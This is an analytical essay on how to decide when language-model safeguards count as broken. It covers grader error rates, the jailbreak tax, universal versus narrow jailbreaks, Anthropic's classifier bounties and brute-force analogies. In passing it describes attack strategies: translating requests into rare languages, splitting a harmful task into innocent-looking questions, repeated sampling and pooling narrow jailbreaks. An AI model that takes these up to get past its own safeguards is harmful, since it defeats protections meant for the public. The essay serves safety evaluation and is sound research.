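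The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends for each number of answered requests. The developer adds time for account bans, which it measures in a separate test. A simple model turns these times into an estimate of yearly risk:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

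Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ once with the assistant available and once without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

In this model, safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker wants 300 answers and would ask for 10 a day, so the work would take 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days in total, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers will give up before then. A universal jailbreak that takes one day to find would cut the total to 31 days.

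Even a universal jailbreak wouldn't necessarily refute the top claim. Clymer and colleagues simulated one that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to rise above $T$, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. The hypothetical developer promises to fix such problems or restrict access within one month. If it keeps that promise, the safeguards are not broken in the sense of this claim, even though a universal jailbreak was available for weeks. Neither figure is an estimate for a real model, because the three months depend on the example numbers and Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily.

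Critics can't easily refute the top claim by watching for harm. Large-scale harm is rare, so a year without any is weak evidence that the expected harm is low. One disaster would be much stronger evidence that it is high, but would come too late to be useful. Critics will usually have to attack the supporting claims instead. They might show that the test requests don't resemble what real attackers ask, that the red team was less capable than real novices, that the model behaves differently when it is being tested, or that the developer takes three months to respond instead of one.

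If they succeed, they show that the developer's argument fails, but the risk might still be below $T$ for other reasons. The claim is then unsupported, and people will disagree about whether to call that "broken", which probably depends on who carries the burden of proof. A regulator who requires developers to demonstrate safety before release can treat an unsupported claim as a failed one.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also think this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker can do serious harm with a few requests, since the developer would have no time to react.

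### Four things "harmful output" can mean

To test any of these claims, testers have to decide which replies would refute it. Suppose the model doesn't refuse a disguised request for ransomware. Its reply might be off topic. It might contain material that the developer's policy forbids but that is wrong, or correct code that is no use to this attacker.

Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success can greatly overstate how often an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three small open models. Their simplest grader counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By that test the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second grader, a language model that followed written scoring instructions, counted 4 successes, or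 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% is clearly not a rate of harmful answers, but 2.7% may not be the true rate either, because the researchers had no human labels for the full set.

A reply violates policy if it contains something the developer has forbidden, whether or not the content is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used roughly this standard. Its human labellers rated how far a model complied with a harmful request, and they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. This is a sensible way to study whether a model is willing to help, but it is less suitable for studying danger, because malicious code does no damage if it doesn't run.

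Checking whether the content is accurate takes expertise, and sometimes a laboratory. FAR.AI's human labellers required specific, actionable guidance and, for technical requests, enough detail for an expert to judge whether the answer was right. But the labellers were not subject experts and did not judge this themselves. FAR.AI's automatic graders compare each reply with a list of content that another, already jailbroken model tended to include, so they can't reliably catch a mistake that both models make. A "universal jailbreak" on FAR.AI's leaderboard therefore produces detailed, relevant answers to most requests, but nobody has confirmed that the answers are correct.

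Whether accurate content would help a real attacker depends on what the attacker already knows and can find elsewhere, so an answer can violate a policy without helping. An attacker can also get help without any policy violation by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look innocent.

The right test depends on the defender's claim. A policy violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its developer's policy, but refuting a claim about the level of misuse requires evidence that the model's answers help attackers.

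### Can anyone define harm?

In his talk, Carlini said he didn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 every time a model gives instructions for building a bomb, and 0 otherwise. He later developed the argument with three colleagues in *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper argues that "harmful" content has no formal definition, so researchers can't measure progress on jailbreaks as they could for images. Researchers first used crude substitutes, such as searching for refusal phrases. They now mostly ask another language model to judge, which still leaves "harmful" undefined.

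A defence's score can mislead people if the developer filters the model's output with a classifier that resembles the grader. The filter will remove the replies that the grader would have marked as harmful, and the harmful replies it misses will tend to be ones that the grader misses too. The defence will therefore get a nearly perfect score even if some harmful replies get through.

Rando and colleagues also describe a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The reply contains harmful text, so the request is a successful attack under the rule that any prompt leading to harmful content counts. But the user has learned nothing and found no new weakness, so a grader can't always tell from the output alone whether an attack succeeded.

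Cryptographers avoid a similar problem with digital signatures by requiring the attacker to sign a *new* message, which a referee can check against a list of messages already signed. A grader could likewise require a jailbreak to produce harmful information that was not in the prompt. But information can be partly new, or new to one attacker and familiar to another, and a grader can't settle those cases by checking a list.

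Some researchers reply that jailbreaks are simpler than image attacks in one respect. An image classifier has to label some images "guacamole" and not others, whereas a model should never explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues accept that this goal is simpler to state, but they answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers, so someone still has to decide which answers the rule prohibits.

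Their argument is stronger against broad claims, such as "the model is harmless", than against narrow ones. For example, a tester can run a piece of code on an isolated computer and see whether it encrypts the files. People also agree fairly well about many answers even without a formal definition. When two of FAR.AI's labellers independently judged the same replies, their agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people who aren't experts can agree and still be wrong. Rando and colleagues point out that most people can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would yield a useful design.

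They think jailbreak demonstrations can still be valuable when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify it. For scientific work, they recommend smaller problems with exact definitions.

### How often graders are wrong

Most published success rates come from automatic graders, because having people read thousands of replies is too slow and expensive. Recent studies have compared these graders with human labels and found agreement ranging from good to hardly better than chance.

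*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common graders on two sets of labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. The JailbreakBench grader, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, did worse. It agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the replies it marked as successes were failures. Its agreement was high despite these errors because most replies in that set were failures, and each failure it recognised counted as agreement.

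Graders also make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 labelled replies to compare a classifier trained for the task with three general language models. The classifier caught 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were false alarms. The language models raised false alarms at broadly similar rates but caught between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer flipped their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

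*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most discouraging results. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models, then tested four graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The graders were right only slightly more often than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, but in this study its accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests was about 45% for one model and 58% for another.

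Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. They gave people only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. Mu's first set includes refusals, which are easy to grade. The near-chance result on the hard cases matters a lot for reported jailbreaks, because some grader has marked those replies as harmful too, but it doesn't mean that graders are useless overall. It is less clear how many of the flagged replies were false alarms, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but gives the percentages the other way round. If the counts are right, nearly four in five were false alarms.

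False alarms weaken the rule that one success refutes a claim. FAR.AI's grader wrongly marks only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If its errors were independent, a batch of 100 failed attacks would still produce at least one false success about 90% of the time ($1 - 0.977^{100}$). An attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first apparent success will therefore tend to find the grader's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which relies on heavy repeated sampling, had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. When the evidence against a claim is a single reply, a competent person should read that reply before anyone declares the claim refuted.

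Missed successes cause the opposite error. Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's grader against human labels on 600 attempts and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for counting it as universal. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average. The misses can't be spread this evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high, so finding none is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

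The true error rate may also be somewhat higher than these figures suggest. FAR.AI's labellers rechecked every case where they had disagreed with the grader and none where they had agreed, so the review could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A developer whose model has produced forbidden answers can still argue that jailbreaks make models less capable. Handling an elaborately disguised request might use up so much of a model's capacity that its answers become useless. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If it were large and dependable, a jailbreak could defeat the refusal training without adding much to the danger.

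Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the jailbreak tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, and 19 hid the request in some kind of code. To avoid having to judge harm, the researchers used five benchmarks of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, with known answers. They asked each model the questions plainly, then inside each jailbreak. They also tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

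The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). The strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised questions that weaker ones can't. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question unchanged, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

The loss varied a lot around these averages. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to do by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Small losses at each step could add up to something like this. If each step of a ten-step task were 7.7% less likely to succeed than usual, and the steps were independent, the chance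 of completing all ten would fall by about 55%.

All 28 jailbreaks in the study insert the question into a fixed template or encode it by a fixed rule. The study therefore leaves out attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, which may cause much larger losses. Earlier work by Nikolić and colleagues, as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, found losses of over 90% for these attacks, perhaps because the rewriting changes what the request asks for. That work used older models, so it is unclear how large the loss would be today. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

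I think the evidence is nevertheless strong enough to reject "jailbroken answers are useless" as a general defence.

The defence is weakest for strong models answering single questions, where attackers keep nearly all of the model's ability. It may still hold for a particular weak model, a clumsy jailbreak or a long task, but the developer would have to test that combination. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they write a safety case. Clymer and colleagues already avoid this in their safety case, where they assume in their simulation that a model whose safeguards have failed is as capable as one that never had any.

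## One harmful answer or a method that keeps working

A jailbroken model can answer single questions nearly as well as an unguarded one, but hardly anyone could build a weapon from a single answer. Many testers therefore call safeguards broken only when they find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful questions, and treat one harmful reply as a lesser failure. This standard is reasonable for some attackers but not for others.

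### Why one lucky answer may be worth little

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the standard. The paper is mainly about people without scientific training who want a language model to guide them to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They need help beyond general knowledge with most steps of a long process, and they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that works reliably on nearly every question.

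An appendix to the paper gives a simple model of this, in which an attacker must complete all $N$ steps of a project. The attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer, 50% with half the detail, and 5% otherwise. With fully detailed answers for every step, the chance of finishing a ten-step project is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With a fully detailed answer for only one step and a 5% chance on each of the other nine, it is $0.95 \times 0.05^9$, or about two in a trillion.

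Sharma and colleagues used the same model to estimate how much their safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success. Based on the most successful participant in their tests, they assumed that an attacker gets a full answer on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 77% ($0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5$). In a one-step project the safeguards make little difference, cutting the chance of success from 95% to 77%. In a ten-step project they cut it from 60% to 7%, and in a fifty-step project from 8% to about 0.0002%, a drop of about 36,000-fold. Sharma and colleagues, who take the median of many simulated projects instead of the average, put the fifty-step drop at about 100,000-fold.

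Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and real attackers would do better than it predicts because they can repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question. The 5% figure also describes someone who can do almost nothing alone.

### How much must a universal jailbreak cover?

Testers agree that a universal jailbreak must be reusable, but they disagree on how much it must unlock. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain and to produce highly detailed answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model. He compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with getting a model to say one toxic thing. FAR.AI uses a 75% threshold and, in *Introducing the AI Security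 Leaderboard*, also distinguishes "a reusable key" from a lucky one-off.

FAR.AI's rule is the easiest to apply, but it treats all requests as equally important. A jailbreak that gets answers to 80% of them meets the rule, even if it fails on the one step that attackers can't manage alone. Davies's definition is closer to what people fear, but it sets no numerical threshold, so two testers could disagree about whether a jailbreak with a 60% success rate is reliable enough to help someone complete a harmful task.

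Results also depend on the domain. Most of the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found by random search worked in only one of five domains. Davies says his team can take hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. A report of a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the domain.

Anthropic used a different rule when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs and are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A jailbreak counted as universal only if that single jailbreak got detailed answers to every question on a fixed list.

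### The private bounty

Anthropic first ran a private bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries, of which the classifiers blocked at least three. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The lower bound is presumably why the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000".

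Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the defences, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. To grade a reply, Anthropic listed the key facts in answers from a model without refusal training, and another model counted how many of those facts the reply contained. A reply passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unrestricted answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which replies had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

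None of the 113 reports included passing replies to all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total and concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

In one report that seemed to succeed, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues excluded the result because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair if the claim is about the classifier, but a claim about the whole system should count the error, since an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for commercial use.

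If answering only some of the ten questions had been enough, participants would have broken the prototype many times. Nine reports contained passing replies to more than six questions, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest question. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the research, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. In his view, a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

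A stricter rule would have made the defence look stronger. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The nine best reports may also look better than they were, because the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They either reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or got very long replies that happened to meet many of the grading criteria.

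### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

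Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second entry borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and adapt the method considerably for some others. The other two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic did not consider their methods universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

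The verdict therefore depended on both what the model had revealed and whether the method was reusable. According to The Decoder, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. If the rule had been only that one person could get every forbidden answer, the safeguards would already have counted as broken that day.

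A rule that counted any single answer would have been too easy to meet. All 339 participants passed the first question, which asked for safety precautions when handling a nerve agent. Willison pasted the same question into another company's chatbot, DeepSeek's R1, and got a confident answer without a jailbreak.

Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them as attacks appeared. On the other hand, a real attacker might have more than a week and more to gain than $20,000.

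### What later classifiers have shown

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four further bounties, each on a different system. The first resembled the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for the input and the output. Attackers had learned to get replies that looked innocent without the question, so the second used an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The third saved computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier. The fourth, the production version, used signals from inside the model for its first check and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

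Each bounty had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of them.

| System | Queries from participants | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
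| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows why the 2025 result should be read with caution. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in thousands of hours, but participants found four for a similar, less strict design, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. The zero for the two-stage system also excludes universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

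The production version's record is better but rests on a single high-risk jailbreak. If it had been no more robust than the first system, participants would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, gave participants the old ones to practise on and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks more likely to succeed, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

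Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the pass rule. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority" of the questions, but they count only jailbreaks that got answers to all eight in their results. The one high-risk jailbreak for the production version got answers to at least six, so it could be universal under the paper's definition, although the paper reports none.

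In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that defeated the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The production version was built to guard that model, though the attack may have faced different classifiers. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic again reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing. It describes a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards, so people could disagree about whether one that works on 60% of requests counts.

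### Asking again

An attacker can send the same prompt again and hope for a different reply. By the formula given earlier, $1-(1-p)^k$, a jailbreak that works on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred.

Repetition can turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Suppose a template works 1% of the time on each of ten questions. An attacker who tries each question 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting each answer, but about a 1% chance of getting all ten ($0.63^{10}$). With 500 tries per question, the chance of getting all ten rises to about 94%.

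A novice would still struggle to use this method. They could easily discard the refusals, but they couldn't tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. They would also have to send 5,000 messages without the developer closing the account.

The formula gives misleading results when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a tester sends 100 different requests once each and gets one harmful answer, a success rate of 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of working, trying each one 100 times would produce harmful answers to about 63 of them. But if the model always answers one particular request and never answers the others, 100 tries each would still work for only that one.

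Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect with 100 harmful prompts when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. The average does not show this change, which would matter to a persistent attacker because repeating a prompt helps only if it works occasionally, rather than always or never.

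### Why rates from different studies often can't be ranked

Suppose researchers report that a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. These rates aren't comparable if one comes from the best of many attempts and the other from a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a result nobody would accept however many patients took part.

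Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them and both measurements are accurate. To meet the first condition, testers have to define what counts as success, which requests they sample from, what the attacker may do and how they combine repeated attempts. A larger sample won't fix a mismatch in any of these.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, by changing how many replies each could collect. In the first comparison, one attack rewrote each request repeatedly and could collect up to 25 replies, while the other put the request inside a science-fiction story and got one reply. The rewriting attack won by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each attack five replies, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. They had also cut it from five separate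 searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole swing.

Even two figures from the same paper may not be comparable. The 86% success rate mentioned earlier, for Claude without classifiers, comes from Sharma and colleagues, who also report that a second set of attacks succeeded only about 14% of the time on a version of the same model, again without classifiers. The first set was synthetic, and the researchers had removed every prompt that failed against a model without refusal training. The second was a sample of prompts from bounty participants. Those prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time even on a model without refusal training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The two sets also had different thresholds for success. Comparisons within each set are still informative. For example, adding classifiers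 cut the success rate in the second set from about 14% to 0.5%.

### When one answer is enough

Anthropic usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because its narrowness limits what an attacker can do with it. That reasoning is sound when the attacker is a novice who needs help at every step, but much weaker when the attacker needs help with only a single step.

Suppose the attacker in the ten-step project can already do nine steps with 95% reliability but has only a 5% chance on the tenth. Without help, they would finish the project about 3% of the time. One detailed answer to the right question would raise that to 60%, which is as much as a universal jailbreak would give them. If the jailbreak that supplies the answer fails on every other question in the domain, the safeguards would still count as intact under both FAR.AI's threshold and Anthropic's rule.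 In cyber security, an attack may consist of a single working program.

A defender could reply that people with nine of the ten skills are rare and can probably find the tenth elsewhere. If so, the claim that no universal jailbreak exists is really about novices, and the developer should say so. Sharma and colleagues advise testers to choose questions that real attackers would need answered. Testers could also choose a few questions for which even one correct answer counts as a failure, and keep the universal standard for the rest.

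### Many narrow jailbreaks

An attacker can also get answers across a whole domain without a universal jailbreak. Two participants in Anthropic's public demonstration did this on a small scale, getting all eight answers with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal.

Whether narrow jailbreaks are as bad as a universal one depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, as the one high-risk jailbreak for Anthropic's production version did, and a narrow one takes three hours and unlocks a single question. Ten answers take 30 hours either way. Three hundred answers take 900 hours with narrow jailbreaks and still only 30 with the universal one. But many people could share the 900 hours and publish what they find, and anyone who downloaded the full collection would have nearly everything a universal jailbreak offers.

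It is also unclear whether such a collection counts as universal. Sharma and colleagues allow a universal jailbreak to be automated, so a program that tries fifty narrow jailbreaks in turn until one works arguably qualifies, even though none of the fifty would on its own. FAR.AI scores each fixed combination of techniques separately and would count none of the fifty as universal. Testers could avoid this dispute by also reporting how much of a domain an attacker can unlock with all the jailbreaks they have found. Sharma and colleagues did a version of this when they pooled each participant's reports.

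## Whether "faster than brute force" can apply to prompts

Somebody had to choose FAR.AI's 75% threshold and Anthropic's fixed lists of questions. Cryptographers don't need to choose a threshold for AES, because the work of trying every key sets one before anyone attacks the cipher. An equivalent rule for AI models would count a safeguard as broken once some attack gets past it with less work than trying every possible prompt. This rule would need the same premises as the cryptographer's definition. The set of possible prompts is finite, but its size is nearly useless as a threshold. It is also doubtful that the search takes the same work whoever runs it, that the searcher can tell when a prompt has worked, or that any developer claims no attack beats trying every prompt.

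### The number of prompts depends on a length limit

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini put the number of different tokens a language model can read at about 100,000, so there are about $100{,}000^n$ possible prompts of $n$ tokens. That makes $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, roughly a sentence, and $10^{1000}$ of 200 tokens. Even eight tokens allow $10^{40}$ prompts, about 30 times the number of AES-128 keys.

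The set of possible prompts is finite in practice because every model has a context length, the most text it can take in at once. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) treats the set as infinite in theory but notes that the context length caps it for a real model. A model with a context length of a million tokens has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible full-length prompts. This number is easy to calculate but has little to do with safeguards. A developer who raises the limit from 20 tokens to 200 raises the brute-force threshold from $10^{100}$ to $10^{1000}$ without making the model any harder to attack.

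The threshold is also too high to separate one model from another. Trying $10^{18}$ prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them, a negligible part of $10^{100}$. Every jailbreak that anyone finds will take far less work than exhaustive search, so "broken" would mean only that somebody has found a jailbreak, which is true of nearly every model.

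### The share of prompts that work

A searcher doesn't have to reach the end of the list. Suppose they draw prompts at random and a share $p$ of all prompts work. The average number of tries before the first success is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The size of the space doesn't appear in this formula. If one prompt in a million works, then $10^{94}$ of the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts work, and so do $10^{994}$ of the $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token prompts. Random search takes about a million tries in either case.

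The distinction hardly matters for a cipher, because normally only one key works. The share of keys that work is then one divided by the size of the key space, and exhaustive search and random search take about the same amount of work. A model may have very many working prompts, and we can't infer what share of prompts work from how many exist.

Security researchers sometimes compare fields by success rates in this way. The joke about bits of security, which Carlini retold from David Evans's talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), doesn't require counting the possible inputs.

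Replacing size with density would rescue the proposal if somebody could work out $p$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) sets out what that requires. There must be a rule $D$ for drawing prompts, a model $M$, and a formal yes-or-no property $C$ of its outputs. The quantity to estimate is then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[C(M(x)) = 1\bigr].$$

Sampling works when $p$ is larger than about one divided by the number of samples. Below that, the tester almost always sees no successes. A tester who sends a million prompts can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, though the second model would take ten billion times as many tries to break. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling can't estimate even probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. The paper proposes a method that uses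 the model's internal activity and breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Better estimators may extend the range, but they still need a formal property $C$, and Rando and colleagues argue that nobody has one for harm. The 2024 paper tests a much simpler property, whether the model's next token is a particular one.

It is also unclear what it means for a prompt to "work" when the model picks its replies partly at random. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that training usually makes harmful replies less likely without making them impossible. If so, every prompt works occasionally, and $p$ is an average chance of success rather than a count of the prompts that work. Repeating one plain request would then also be a brute-force search, over a space of one prompt. In the paper's experiments, harmful replies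 became rarer with more filtering but never disappeared. This is weak evidence, because the experiments used a keyword test to identify harmful replies. Some services also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which can make particular replies impossible.

### One model, three brute-force costs

The rule for drawing prompts, $D$, makes the largest difference. The table shows invented figures for one model and one goal, obtaining working ransomware, at one cent per try.

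| How the searcher draws prompts | Share that work | Average tries | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, each picked at random from the whole vocabulary | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{28}$ dollars |
| Plain requests for ransomware, picked from a large collection of rewordings | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| The request combined with randomly chosen published jailbreak techniques | 1 in 50 | 50 | $0.50 |

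Suppose a researcher now finds a jailbreak after 1,000 tries. That is 100 times faster than drawing from the plain requests and 20 times slower than combining published techniques at random. The safeguard therefore counts as broken if the baseline is plain requests, but not if it is random combinations of published techniques, and no property of the model determines which baseline to use.

Real tests show smaller gaps of the same kind. When Timm and colleagues combined known techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When experts chose which techniques to combine, 385 of 500 (77%) were. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked small open models mainly by adding random noise to a harmful request, and set the noise level so that 1% to 5% of attempts would succeed on each model. That is a reasonable way to make models comparable in a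 study of how success grows with repeated tries, but it makes the success rate depend on a setting the experimenter controls.

The differences in difficulty between requests, which make repeated tries hard to interpret, also distort estimates of the average number of tries needed. Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed on one try in ten and the other half on one try in 100,000. The average number of tries needed is about 50,000, because the hard requests take nearly all of them, but the average success rate of about 5% would suggest only 20. Biroli's fitted model implies that for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a request one standard deviation harder than typical needs between six and seven times as many tries, a difference that a single brute-force figure for the whole model would hide.

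### Why image researchers have a boundary

The size of the space can't be the main obstacle, because researchers who attack image classifiers work with enormous spaces too. Each small colour picture in the test set Carlini used consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who may shift each number by up to 8 steps in either direction has 17 choices for each, and so up to $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, altered versions of one picture. That is far more than there are 200-token prompts. Carlini thinks text might be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer dimensions.

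Nobody tries all those pictures, but the boundary is useful because every picture inside it has the same known right answer. Everyone who attacks or defends a classifier also works within it, so they can compare results.

Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed to limit how much an attacker could change a picture because the right answer depends on what the picture shows. An attacker who swaps a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog has not fooled the model. Limiting the change to each pixel is a rough way to make sure the picture still shows the same thing. With jailbreaks, the model must not give harmful help whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker may replace the whole prompt, and there is no obvious limit on how much it can change.

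Researchers could still agree on a limit. For example, they could start from a fixed harmful request of 20 tokens and let the attacker replace any five, which allows at most about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ prompts. But this would leave out most of the jailbreaks people worry about, which wrap the request in a long story, translate it or spread it over a conversation. The image boundary is also incomplete, and Rando and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that fails inside it is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against other changes. The same would be true of a five-token limit for prompts, which would cover much less of what real attackers do.

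Some attacks don't consist of a single prompt. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that an attacker can split a task into harmless-looking requests. None of these requests succeeds as an attack by itself, so a search through individual prompts would never find the attack. An attacker who has the model's weights can also retrain it, which no list of prompts covers.

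### Unlimited rewordings and imperfect filters

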